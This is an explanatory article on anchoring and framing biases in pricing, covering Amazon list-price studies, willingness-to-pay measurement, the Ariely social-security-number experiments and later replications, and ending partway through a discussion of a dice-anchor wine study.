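# How anchoring, framing and related biases let others steer what people pay and choose

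## What it means for a person's choices to be exploitable

Anchoring, framing and related biases are regular patterns in human judgement in which a detail that has no bearing on what a thing is worth to someone changes what they pay for it or whether they choose it. Psychologists began to catalogue these patterns in the 1970s. Economists took an interest because their standard theory assumes that buyers know what they want and that the wording of an offer doesn't change it. The patterns matter outside the laboratory because whoever writes an offer usually chooses the detail.

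In INFORMS's *When You Buy at a Discount Online, Are You Really Paying More?* (2023), marketing researcher Sungsik Park describes a shopper who buys a vacuum cleaner on Amazon for $190. The page shows a list price of $250 and the words "You save $60". A friend paid $115 for the same machine. When the shopper looks again, the price is back at $115 and the list price is gone. The seller had raised the price and added the list price at the same time, then reversed both changes a few days later.

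Park's shopper is imaginary, and a jump from $115 to $190 is steeper than most, but sellers do present price increases as discounts. *Framing Price Increase as Discount* (Park, Xie and Xie, 2022) tracked Amazon prices over 13 months. Its sample of vacuum cleaners included more than 1,700 products, according to the University of Florida's *Score a discount on Amazon?* (2022), and in 28% of the cases where a new list price appeared, the selling price went up. The average rise was 23%, yet the products' sales rank improved by about 15%. Rank is only a proxy for units sold. The paper's appendix offers more telling evidence by comparing price rises with and without a list price. In one estimate, sales ranks worsened by about 3% when sellers raised a price without showing a list price, as standard economics would predict, and improved by about 11% when a list price came with the rise. Sellers chose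 the timing, so this was not a randomised experiment, though the team found no sign that rivals were charging more at those times.

Even if the list price was accurate, it had no bearing on whether $190 was a good price that week for the same machine that had cost $115.

Shoppers have some reason to take a list price as the sign of a bargain, since most new list prices in the vacuum data came with a price cut or no change. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb like this one, which saves effort and often gives a good enough answer. A *bias* is an error that leans in one direction instead of cancelling out over many people or choices, and heuristics produce biases where they fail. The $250 was an *anchor*, a number that a person considers before giving an estimate or a price and that pulls the answer towards it. The words "You save $60" relied on a *framing effect*, a change in choice caused by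 describing the same options differently. The seller could just as truthfully have written "$75 more than last week". In the usual medical example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) repeats, patients seem readier to choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% fatality rate.

Two measures of value recur throughout research on these effects. *Willingness to pay* (WTP) is the most a person would pay to get a thing. At that price, the buyer is indifferent between the thing and the money (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020, *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*). *Willingness to accept* (WTA) is the least a person would accept to give a thing up, or to put up with something unpleasant, such as a minute of loud noise. Standard theory treats both as facts about the person. In *Malleability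 and inaccessibility of preferences*, a lecture at MIT, Schilbach (2020) gives the rival view that people are often unsure how much they like a thing, so they work out a value on the spot, and an irrelevant cue can affect that value.

### What a persuader can change

A persuader may change which option a person chooses, how much the person pays, or whether the person buys at all. A shopper who has already decided to buy a vacuum cleaner may switch brands at the same price and lose nothing. Another may buy the model she came for and pay $75 too much. A third may buy a new one even though his old machine works well. The Amazon data bear directly on the amount paid but are less clear about the other two effects, because a better sales rank could come from people who switched brands or from people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

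A change in willingness to pay (WTP) doesn't always change spending. Suppose a cue raises a customer's WTP for a lamp from $40 to $48. If the shop charges $35, she would have bought it anyway. If it charges $60, she still won't buy it. The cue changes her decision only if the price is above $40 and no higher than $48. So a large shift in WTP in a laboratory can correspond to almost no change in revenue for a shop with fixed prices, while a small shift can matter a lot if many customers' WTP is close to the price. A seller who can change prices has more to gain, since customers who were paying $35 will now pay up to $48.

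### Steering and exploitation

*Steering* means changing what a person chooses, whether or not the change harms them. A surgeon steers a patient by quoting the survival rate because the operation is the patient's best chance, and a cafeteria manager steers diners by putting the fruit at eye level. Both use a *nudge*, a change in presentation that leaves prices and the available options unchanged. *Exploitation* is steering that benefits the persuader at the chooser's expense.

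The last three words of that definition depend on a comparison. Say the vacuum cleaner is worth $200 to the shopper who paid $190. She is $10 better off than with no vacuum cleaner, but $75 worse off than if she had paid the usual price of $115. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. It separates harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off than before, from mutually beneficial exploitation, in which both sides gain but the terms are unfair. It also traces to Aquinas and Locke the idea that the going market price is the just one, and by that standard the shopper's loss would be $75. To judge the effect of a cue, the natural comparison is with what the person would have chosen and paid without it. If the shopper would have paid $115, her loss is again $75. Park and his colleagues evidently have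 some such comparison in mind when they write that sellers profit "at consumers' expense".

Defenders of nudges rightly point out that some framing is unavoidable, since a surgeon has to mention either survival or death first. But that doesn't excuse every use of framing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a packed subway train who cannot help bumping into people, but who uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out of the door so that the rival will be late for his interview. The entry also discusses an influential definition of manipulation, from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, as hidden influence. This fits anchors and frames well, but it fits nagging badly because people notice when they are being nagged. Whether an influence is hidden is also a separate question from whether it harms the chooser, since the surgeon's patient may never notice the framing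 and may still be better off for it.

### How to tell that a choice was worse

If people work out values on the spot, it is unclear who should judge whether a willing purchase was a bad one. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of what the person cares about and a perfect ability to calculate would have chosen differently. They deliberately avoid the word "mistake", since a shopper who grabs the first kettle on the shelf may overpay by $3 but save half an hour, which can be a sensible trade.

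The clearest evidence that a person's choices are exploitable is that they choose a *dominated option*, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. An observer can tell that this is a poor choice without knowing the person's tastes. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, found such options among the plans that employers offer. At roughly half of firms, the plan with the high deductible (the amount an employee pays before the insurer contributes) left employees better off financially across a wide range of medical needs. The expected saving was typically over $500 a year, often with no extra financial risk. Yet Liu and Sydnor also suggest that this pattern may arise because employers pass on differences in average cost, so an employee can lose $500 by choosing a dominated plan even if nobody intended to exploit them.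 Most purchases are also harder to judge than these plans because the options differ in more than price, as when two vacuum cleaners differ in weight and noise.

When no option is better in every respect, an observer can show people that their choices conflict and see whether they reverse them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried this with real money. They first asked people which rules they wanted their choices between lotteries to obey. One rule was transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. (People who break it by choosing in a circle are open to a "money pump", in which a trader charges them for each swap around the circle.) Another was the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that a diner who picks soup from a menu of soup, salad and pasta should still pick soup when the pasta runs out. About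 85% of people wanted such rules, and only about 10% wanted deliberately unappealing opposites of them. Many then broke the rules they had endorsed. When the experimenters pointed out the conflict, people changed the lottery choice in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the contradiction unresolved in just over a third.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) narrowed that result in *Reconsidering mistakes*. They analysed the original data separately for each rule and found that people treated violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, the two described above. Their new experiment, with 451 people, tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives and confirmed the finding, with smaller effects. They suspect that people don't notice violations of the harder rules even after a prompt. If so, people who don't reverse a choice don't necessarily endorse it.

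The test that best fits the vacuum cleaner example is whether the buyer regrets her choice once informed. This means showing her the price history and asking whether she would buy again at $190. The regret must be about the decision rather than how things turned out, and people confuse the two. Bernheim and colleagues, whose experiments covered more than 74,000 decisions, found that people often report low confidence in a choice only because they are unsure they will be lucky. Checking whether people understood the facts is more reliable, but it missed a substantial share of the choices that an objective measure showed could be improved. Some influences also leave the chooser with nothing to complain about. Schilbach describes work by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which passers-by judged a row of clothing and heavily favoured whatever lay furthest to the right. Nobody mentioned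 position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers asked.

### Measuring willingness to pay

An experimenter can't find out whether a cue changed someone's willingness to pay (WTP) simply by asking, because the answers won't be honest. A buyer who must pay whatever price she names has a reason to name less than the most she would pay. The usual remedy is a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964 in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*.

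A buyer states the most she would pay for a mug, say $20. The experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is $20 or less, she buys the mug at that price. If it is higher, she does not buy the mug. Her stated maximum determines whether she buys, but does not affect the price she pays.

Suppose the mug really is worth $20 to her, and compare the truth with an overstatement and an understatement:

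| Price drawn | States $20 | States $25 | States $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | buys, gains $8 | buys, gains $8 | buys, gains $8 |
| $17 | buys, gains $3 | buys, gains $3 | no purchase, misses a $3 gain |
| $23 | no purchase | buys, loses $3 | no purchase |
| $30 | no purchase | no purchase | no purchase |

Overstating changes the outcome only when the price lands between $20 and $25, in which case she has to buy at a loss. If she understates, she misses a bargain when the price lands between $15 and $20, and otherwise the outcome is the same. In general, if the mug is worth *v* to her and the price is *p*, she gains *v* − *p* by buying it. She wants to buy whenever that is positive and never when it is negative, and stating exactly *v* ensures this.

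But small errors cost her little. If every price from $0 to $40 is equally likely, stating $25 costs her about 31 cents on average, and stating $21 costs just over one cent. So although she has no reason to lie, she has little reason to work out her value to the exact dollar.

Schilbach describes a variant in which the buyer gets a list of prices and marks "buy" or "not buy" beside each. Someone who marks "buy" up to $2 and "not buy" from $2.50 has a willingness to pay between those two prices. When the procedure measures willingness to accept, the seller names a minimum price and sells at the drawn price if it is at least that high.

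This rules out bargaining tactics as an explanation for changes in bids, but it doesn't guarantee that the value itself is stable. In one famous experiment, students' bids moved with an irrelevant number, the last digits of their social security numbers.

In an *incentivised experiment*, participants' answers determine real payments or purchases. In many studies of anchoring and framing, participants only say what they would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt pooled 77 studies that measured both hypothetical and real willingness to pay (WTP) for the same product, and found that hypothetical answers were 21% higher on average. At that rate, someone who would actually pay $20 says about $24. The gap was wider for expensive products, presumably because an imaginary purchase does not have to fit within a budget. The gap does not by itself show how inaccurate a measured anchoring effect is. Studies with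 real stakes are needed to tell whether a cue that raises hypothetical answers by a tenth would do the same when people have to pay, or whether its effect would fade because people had relied on the number they were shown only when nothing was at stake.

### Effect size and publication bias

Experiments on mugs, wine and insurance report results in different units, so researchers convert them into an *effect size* (written *d* or *g*), which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. Suppose people who saw a high number bid $22 for a mug on average, people who saw a low number bid $20, and bids within each group typically vary by about $10 around the average (the standard deviation). The effect size is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. If bids follow a bell curve, about 58% of the high-number group would bid more than the low-number group's average, compared with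 50% if the number had no effect. If bids varied by only $4, the same $2 difference would give an effect size of 0.5. An effect size therefore measures a cue's influence relative to ordinary differences between people, so a seller estimating revenue also needs the difference in dollars.

*Publication bias* is the overstatement of an effect that arises when null results go unpublished. Suppose five laboratories test the same cue and find effect sizes of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0 and −0.2, which average 0.16. If journals print only the two largest, readers see an average of 0.45, nearly three times as much, even though every laboratory did honest work. Small studies make the problem worse. With 50 people in each group, an estimate has to reach roughly 0.4 to be statistically significant by the conventional test. If the true effect is 0.2, any significant positive estimate is therefore at least about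 double the true effect. When researchers repeat such experiments and report every result, they tend to find smaller effects. The weaker effects that Bayle and colleagues found fit that pattern, but they also recruited online, whereas the main original experiment took place in a laboratory, which may explain some of the difference.

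## How an arbitrary number changes what people say a thing is worth

A number can change people's estimates even when, unlike a list price, it plainly has no relevance to the question. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose number was 10, and 45% in the group whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

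The starting number can also come from a person's own arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product, written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 for one group and in ascending order for the other. Hardly anyone can finish that in five seconds, so the students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

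These questions have correct answers that most people don't know. We might expect people to know their own tastes better, and so to value a bottle of wine the same whatever number they had just seen.

### Bids that followed social security numbers

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether an arbitrary number changes what people will pay, using 55 MBA students at the first meeting of a market research course at MIT. They showed the students six products with an average retail price of about $70 and briefly described each one without mentioning its price. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, so that 34 became $34, and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for it.

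The students' answers could lead to a real purchase, limited to one product each. A random device selected either the yes-or-no answer or the stated maximum, and if it selected the maximum, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure decided the sale. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), reports that the experimenters also reminded the students that the digits were random.

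The table sorts the students into fifths by their digits and gives the average willingness to pay (WTP) in each fifth:

| Social security digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Ordinary wine | Better wine | Design book | Chocolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 | $12.82 | $9.55 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 | $16.18 | $10.64 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 | $15.82 | $12.45 |
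| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 | $19.27 | $13.27 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 | $30.00 | $20.64 |

If the digits were evenly spread, they averaged about 10 in the lowest fifth and about 90 in the highest, so the anchor rose by about $80 from the top row to the bottom. The average bid for the cordless keyboard rose from $16.09 to $55.64, an increase of $39.55. Each extra dollar in the anchor therefore added about 50 cents to the bid (39.55 ÷ 80 ≈ 0.49).

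The keyboard shows the largest effect of the six products. The same calculation gives 14 cents for the chocolates, between 21 and 32 cents for the other four, and an average of 27 cents across all six. Each fifth contains only about eleven students, so a few keen bidders could shift the figures. More than half of the keyboard's rise comes between the last two fifths, from $34.55 to $55.64, and bids for both wines drop from the second fifth to the middle one. The correlations between digits and bids ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, so the digits account for roughly a tenth to a quarter of the variation in bids. Some later attempts to repeat experiments of this kind found much smaller effects or none, so the keyboard result is more useful as an example of the effect than as an estimate of its usual size.

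### Coherent arbitrariness

The students still ranked the items sensibly, with more than 95% bidding more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. Yet the fifth of students with the highest numbers bid $27.91 on average for the ordinary wine, while the fifth with the lowest numbers bid $11.73 for the better one. Ariely and colleagues call this *coherent arbitrariness*, because the general level of a person's valuations is arbitrary but the differences between them make sense.

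Their explanation starts with the range of prices a person finds acceptable. A student whose number ends in 25 might accept anything from $5 to $30 as a reasonable price for the ordinary wine, and anything from $10 to $50 for the better one. She could easily say whether she would pay $3 or $60. But $25 falls inside both ranges, so her tastes don't determine whether she would pay it. If she says, for whatever reason, that she would buy the ordinary bottle at $25, that answer becomes a precedent. The better bottle must then be worth more than $25 to her, and when the experimenter asks for her maximum, she will name a price above $25 for each.

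This explains the coherence, but not why a high number raises bids. A student who refuses a keyboard at $90 has committed only to valuing it below $90, which rules out almost none of the bids she might make. Ariely and colleagues say they leave the effect of the number to other theories.

An economist who saw only the bids would see people paying more for better goods and might conclude that they had settled tastes. The same goes for a *demand curve*, which shows how much buyers would purchase at each price. Buyers who remember what they paid last week will buy less when the price goes up, even if last week's price was arbitrary to begin with. (They are also poor targets for a money pump, since their choices don't go round in a circle.)

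### Putting a price on an unpleasant noise

The MBA students might have been unsure how useful a trackball was or how much they could resell it for. Ariely and colleagues therefore used a high-pitched scream played through headphones, which people could sample beforehand and could not resell. In the first of these experiments, 132 people, most of them MIT students, listened to it for 30 seconds. The experimenters asked some of them whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and gave the rest no figure. Everyone then named the least they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each, with real payments.

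The least people would accept to hear the noise averaged about 60 cents after the 50-cent question, 40 cents after the 10-cent question and 44 cents with no question. Only the high anchor made a clear difference. The answers were again coherent, as people wanted more money for longer noise, on average 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute. The gap between the groups was still there after nine rounds of pricing the noise and often hearing it. People in the high-anchor group also asked for too much to be paid in more of the rounds. They earned $1.53 on average, against $2.16 in the low-anchor group, though they heard less noise.

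The effect also persisted when the stakes were higher. In the next experiment the noises lasted ten times as long, and 90 students turned the first three digits of their social security numbers into anchors ranging from $0.41 to $9.97. Those with below-median numbers asked for $3.55 on average, and those with above-median numbers asked for $5.76. Afterwards the students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or finding that a carton of milk had gone off. The anchor had no detectable effect on this ranking, so it apparently changed the price students put on the noise but not how unpleasant they found it.

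A student's own first answer worked much like an anchor. Those who began with the 100-second noise asked for $3.78, then raised their price to $7.15 by the 600-second noise. Those who began with the 600-second noise asked for $5.16, then lowered their price to $2.01 by the 100-second noise. Both groups priced the 300-second noise in the middle of the sequence, and those who had started with the shortest noise asked for $5.56, while those who had started with the longest asked for $3.65.

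Ariely and colleagues then let 53 students compete in small auctions, after asking them about either 10 cents or $1. The three lowest bidders in each auction heard the noise and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. The average bid for a minute of noise was 67 cents after the low anchor and $2.11 after the high one. Over nine rounds, the bids within each auction drew closer together, but the level they settled around differed between auctions. Watching the other bidders did not correct the anchor's effect, because everyone in an auction had seen the same number.

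The effect also occurs when no money is involved. In a final experiment, 59 people chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Before choosing, half considered one minute of noise as the alternative to the drink, and half considered three minutes. On average, the first group would put up with 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, and the second group would put up with 162 seconds.

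An opening question can even influence whether people regard an experience as good or bad. In the 2005 follow-up, Ariely and colleagues had 81 students listen to Ariely, their professor, read Walt Whitman's poetry for a minute. Students whose social security number ended in an odd digit said whether they would attend a 15-minute reading if he paid them. Those with an even last digit said whether they would pay to attend. Both questions were on the same page, so everyone could see that chance had decided which one they answered. The students were then asked whether they would attend a free reading, and 49% of those who had considered paying said yes, against 9% of those who had considered being paid. They were only stating their intentions, and the researchers had picked poetry because people might feel either way about it. The result may not extend to goods such as keyboards, which few shoppers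 would doubt are worth having.

### How long an anchored value lasts

In all these experiments, people gave their valuations in the same session as the anchor. Yoon and Fong (2019), in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, brought people back weeks later. In their first study, 150 students drew a random price of up to $99, said whether they would buy each of six products at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Each student had a 5% chance of making a real purchase. In the first session, each extra dollar in the anchor raised the most they would pay by 24 cents, close to the 27-cent average from the MBA students. Roughly half of the effect had gone after a week, but the rest held steady, and eight weeks later an extra dollar in the anchor still added 14 cents. In two online studies, with 628 and 362 people, the effect fell within a week from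 31 to 12 cents and from 33 to 14 cents.

The number had a lasting effect even on people who didn't remember it. At the end of the first study, 41 students recalled it correctly and 105 did not, and the effect was about as strong in both groups. People also weren't just repeating an earlier bid. In the second study, some people answered only the yes-or-no question at first and first stated a maximum a week later. The effect on their bids was as large as the effect on the bids of people who had stated a maximum both times.

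Low anchors had longer-lasting effects than high ones. Yoon and Fong's third study included people who saw no anchor, so they could measure the effect of each separately. A low anchor, set below what three-quarters of this group would pay, reduced willingness to pay by about $18 immediately and by $13 a week later. A high anchor, set above what three-quarters of the group would pay, raised it by about $5 immediately and had no measurable effect after a week. The lasting effect therefore tends to favour the buyer. A seller who relies on a high list price has to show it close to the moment of purchase, whereas a very low price, perhaps a rival's, may keep a customer's willingness to pay down for weeks.

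### Five explanations

To see why an arbitrary number could matter, suppose a shopper thinks a keyboard could reasonably be worth $20 to $50 and has just considered paying $90 for it.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to *insufficient adjustment*. The shopper starts at $90, sees this is too much, comes down a little and checks again. As *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes the theory, she stops at the first value that seems plausible enough, here about $50. If she had started at $10, she would have moved up and stopped at about $20.

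According to *selective accessibility*, the question about $90 leads her to look for reasons the keyboard might be worth that much, such as a long battery life. These reasons still come to mind easily when she names her own price.

According to the *scale distortion* explanation, the anchor changes how she uses numbers rather than her opinion of the keyboard. Next to $90, a price of $50 feels modest, so she uses a larger number to express the same liking. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* gives the example of guessing a giraffe's weight, where 1,000 pounds may seem reasonable until someone considers a much smaller number, which makes 1,000 feel larger.

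She may also infer that keyboards like this one might sell for about $90, since somebody presumably had a reason for mentioning that number.

The last explanation is *uncertainty about what the keyboard is worth to her*. If she knew it was worth exactly $35 to her, no anchor could change her answer. The wider her range of plausible values, the further an anchor can move it. This explanation is compatible with any of the other four, because it covers how far her answer can move but not what moves it. It predicts large effects for unfamiliar products and small ones for people who know the product well.

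The other four differ in what they predict when conditions change:

| Explanation | If she is distracted or hurried | If she knows the number is random | Once she has forgotten the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Stronger effect, because she stops sooner | Same effect | Effect fades |
| Selective accessibility | Weaker effect, because fewer reasons come to mind | Same effect | Effect can last |
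| Scale distortion | No clear prediction | Same effect | Effect fades |
| Inference | No clear prediction | No effect | Effect lasts if she still believes the hint |

### Which explanations survive the tests

Inference can't fully explain the effect, since people followed numbers they knew to be random. Ariely and colleagues also tested this explanation by giving 44 students three anchors in turn, each with a different unpleasant noise. Half considered 10, then 50, then 90 cents, and the other half considered the same amounts in reverse order. If students treated each number as a hint, all three should count equally, whatever their order. But when they priced the third noise, the students who had just considered 90 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had just considered 10 cents asked for 63 cents. The first number still affected their prices more than the most recent one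 did, as we would expect if it had set a precedent.

When a number looks informative, people's inferences from it probably add to the anchoring effect. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people in which anchors had weaker effects when they were less informative about the right answer. Similarly, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by Schley and Weingarten, pooled earlier experiments and found that random numbers had reduced effects or none. A realistic list price should therefore have a stronger effect than the digits of a social security number.

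The same experiment also compared adjustment with selective accessibility. Some participants made their estimates under *cognitive load*, meaning they had to keep their minds on something else at the same time. They followed the anchor more closely, which insufficient adjustment predicts but selective accessibility does not. More extreme anchors also had larger effects, and efforts to correct the bias reduced it. Paying participants for accuracy, using a more precise anchor and putting a page break before the estimate made little or no difference. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* concludes that adjustment and uncertainty (which it calls noise) fit the whole pattern best.

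The result for cognitive load is uncertain, however. Three replications of earlier experiments, with 657 people in total, found no evidence that load changed the size of the effect (Röseler, 2024). Warning people about anchoring made no difference either. The preregistered experiment was three times as large, which is a reason to give it more weight, but the two results still conflict.

A more direct test of adjustment is to vary how much time people have. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, first wrote the theory as a formula. If each step covers a distance *s* and takes *p* seconds, then after *t* seconds a person has moved away from the anchor by

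*s* × ⌊*t* ÷ *p*⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number of steps. The movement ends when the person reaches their last step. If the shopper comes down from $90 by $10 every two seconds, she is at $70 after five seconds and at $50 after eight, where she stops. Anyone who interrupts her at five seconds gets an answer closer to the anchor.

Röseler and colleagues tested whether time pressure strengthens anchoring in four preregistered studies with 898 people. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a number that was about half or twice the true length. Half of the participants had only two minutes for 30 rivers, and they spent a median of 124 seconds on the task, against 266 seconds for the others. Estimates after high anchors exceeded those after low ones by 1,629 km under time pressure and by 1,507 km without it, and the difference between these two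 effects could easily be due to chance. In another study, 368 people answered questions such as how fast a house cat can run. A time limit cut their average response time from about ten seconds to four, but anchoring was again no stronger.

The remaining two studies are less informative about time pressure, because the usual anchoring effect did not appear in them. When people clicked on a line instead of typing a number, their estimates moved away from the anchor. When 60 people chose between two answers by pressing a key, the anchor had no detectable effect. These results suggest that anchoring depends on how people give their answers. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. None of the questions concerned prices, and nobody received a reward for accuracy.

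Röseler and colleagues reject the version of the theory in which people move steadily away from the anchor until they stop. They still think some form of adjustment is the most promising idea, and suggest that people may go too far and then come back. If so, an interrupted answer need not be closer to the anchor than a finished one. They also acknowledge that people in a hurry might take their steps faster rather than take fewer, so time pressure and distraction could have different effects. A shopper with a deadline may check prices more quickly, while a distracted one may check them badly. But nobody has shown that this explains the conflicting results.

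The case for selective accessibility is weaker. Röseler and colleagues consider it already falsified because attempts to repeat its main results failed. The strongest point in its favour is that an anchor's effect on people's valuations can last after they forget the number, and Yoon and Fong interpret their results as support for it. But this lasting effect could have another explanation. A person who decides whether to buy a kettle at $15 probably forms a rough idea of what it is worth to her, by whatever process, and she may remember that idea after she has forgotten the $15.

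Scale distortion also doesn't easily explain the lasting effect, because a forgotten number should no longer make other numbers feel large or small. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested the theory over a shorter period by asking twelve other questions on the same scale between the anchor and the estimate. These questions should have reset people's sense of what counts as a large number, but the original anchor still affected their estimates, and the last number before the estimate had little effect. Scale distortion could still explain the half of the effect that disappears in the first week. It would also explain why students in the noise experiment changed their prices but not their rankings.

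The evidence that uncertainty strengthens anchoring is more consistent. Lee and Morewedge (2021), in *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, ran 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults. People judge large quantities less precisely than small ones, and anchoring effects grew with the quantity, both when people counted dots and when they gave the most they would pay for hotels and donuts. In the experiment with 1,968 people, those who thought they knew more about a subject were less affected. Yoon and Fong found that the anchor had a stronger effect on buyers who contradicted themselves, for instance by refusing a product at $30 and then bidding $35 for it. These buyers were probably less sure what the product was worth to them.

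A seller's anchor is therefore most likely to work on expensive or unfamiliar products. Picking out suggestible customers is much harder. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that the available measures don't reliably identify people who are especially prone to anchoring. A customer who followed an anchor when buying a hotel room may well ignore one when buying a keyboard.

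## When anchors move real payments and when they do not

The MBA students in the 2003 experiment bid 27 cents more for each extra dollar in an arbitrary number, averaged over six products. If shoppers behaved like that, any seller could raise prices by mentioning a large number first. Several teams have since repeated the experiment, or something close to it, with real purchases. Some found sizeable effects and others found none.

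### Attempts to repeat the 2003 results

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, moved the experiment from a classroom to a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each student pressed a key to generate a random number between 0 and 99 in a spreadsheet. For each of six goods, they said whether they would trade it for that many dollars and then named their own price. In each session, the experimenters drew three students at random to trade for real.

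In the version closest to the original study, 78 students stated the most they would pay for each of six goods. Students whose random numbers were in the lowest fifth bid an average of $30.70 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the highest fifth bid $28.31. The highest fifth also bid less than the lowest for four of the other five goods. In the original study, MBA students in the highest fifth had bid more than three times as much for a keyboard as those in the lowest.

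Another 79 students stated the least they would accept to sell such goods. The fifth with the highest random numbers asked for about three times as much for a financial calculator as the fifth with the lowest, but only 1.1 to 1.4 times as much for the other five goods. Fudenberg and his colleagues wondered whether their careful explanation of the pricing procedure had made students less suggestible, so they left it out for a further 79 students and again found little effect. They then had 108 students price simple lotteries, such as a 50% chance of winning $100. The correlation between the random number and the price was at most 0.08 for any lottery.

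Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that anchoring is real but small. Their main reason is that students who drew the highest fifth of numbers asked more for the goods they were selling than students who drew the lowest fifth, in all twelve comparisons. But these comparisons come from only two groups of students. If a few people who ask high prices for everything happened to draw high numbers, they could widen the gap in all six of their group's comparisons.

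The experiment with the unpleasant noise has had a more disputed replication. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) played the same recording to 116 students in Bologna and asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. The lowest payment the students would then accept averaged 19.6 cents after the low anchor and 25.2 cents after the high one, a gap of 29%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment. The effect size was 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.71, so chance could easily account for the gap. Like the original team, Maniadis and his colleagues counted every price above 100 cents as 101 cents. Without that rule, the two averages were practically the same.

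They used the result to make a wider point about how often surprising findings are right and how much replication helps. Suppose researchers test 1,000 surprising ideas, of which 100 are true, with experiments that detect a true effect 80% of the time. They will confirm 80 of the true ideas but also, at the usual 5% threshold, "confirm" 45 of the 900 false ones, so only 64% of their positive results are right. If the experiments are small and detect a true effect just 20% of the time, that falls to 31%. If the researchers repeated the larger experiments on their 125 positive results, 64 of the 80 true findings would pass again but only about two of the 45 false ones would, so about 97% of the findings that passed twice would be right.

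In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) argued that the Bologna experiment was too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a substantial one, so it may not count as a failed replication. Nearly half the prices were 10 cents or less. If an anchor doubled the price a student wanted from 3 cents to 6, the student might well round both to 5, and the effect would not show in the data. Longer noises also raised prices by fewer cents in Bologna than in the original experiment, and relative to the effect of noise length, the anchor's effect was about the same size in both.

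Simonsohn and colleagues also checked whether selective reporting could explain the 2003 results. When researchers try many analyses and publish only those with p-values below 5%, the published values tend to fall just under 5%, whereas a real effect produces many that are far smaller. Four of the five experiments they examined had p-values below 1%, and the fifth was below 2%. Selective reporting is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this test is no substitute for checking the data, and the data from the original noise experiment are lost.

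### A number from a pair of dice

The largest of these replications made it clear to participants that the anchor was random. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) gave 316 students in Amsterdam a claim to a bottle of wine that cost €6.00 or €7.50 in the shops. An experimenter brought a ten-sided die to each student's cubicle, and the student rolled it twice to set a price. A six and then a four, for example, meant €6.40. The student said whether she would sell the bottle at that price, then stated the least she would accept, using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure.

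Students who had rolled above the median asked for €6.07 on average, and those who had rolled below it asked for €5.79, a ratio of 1.05. The ratio between the top and bottom fifths was 1.07, compared with 2.16 to 3.46 for the six products in the 2003 experiment.

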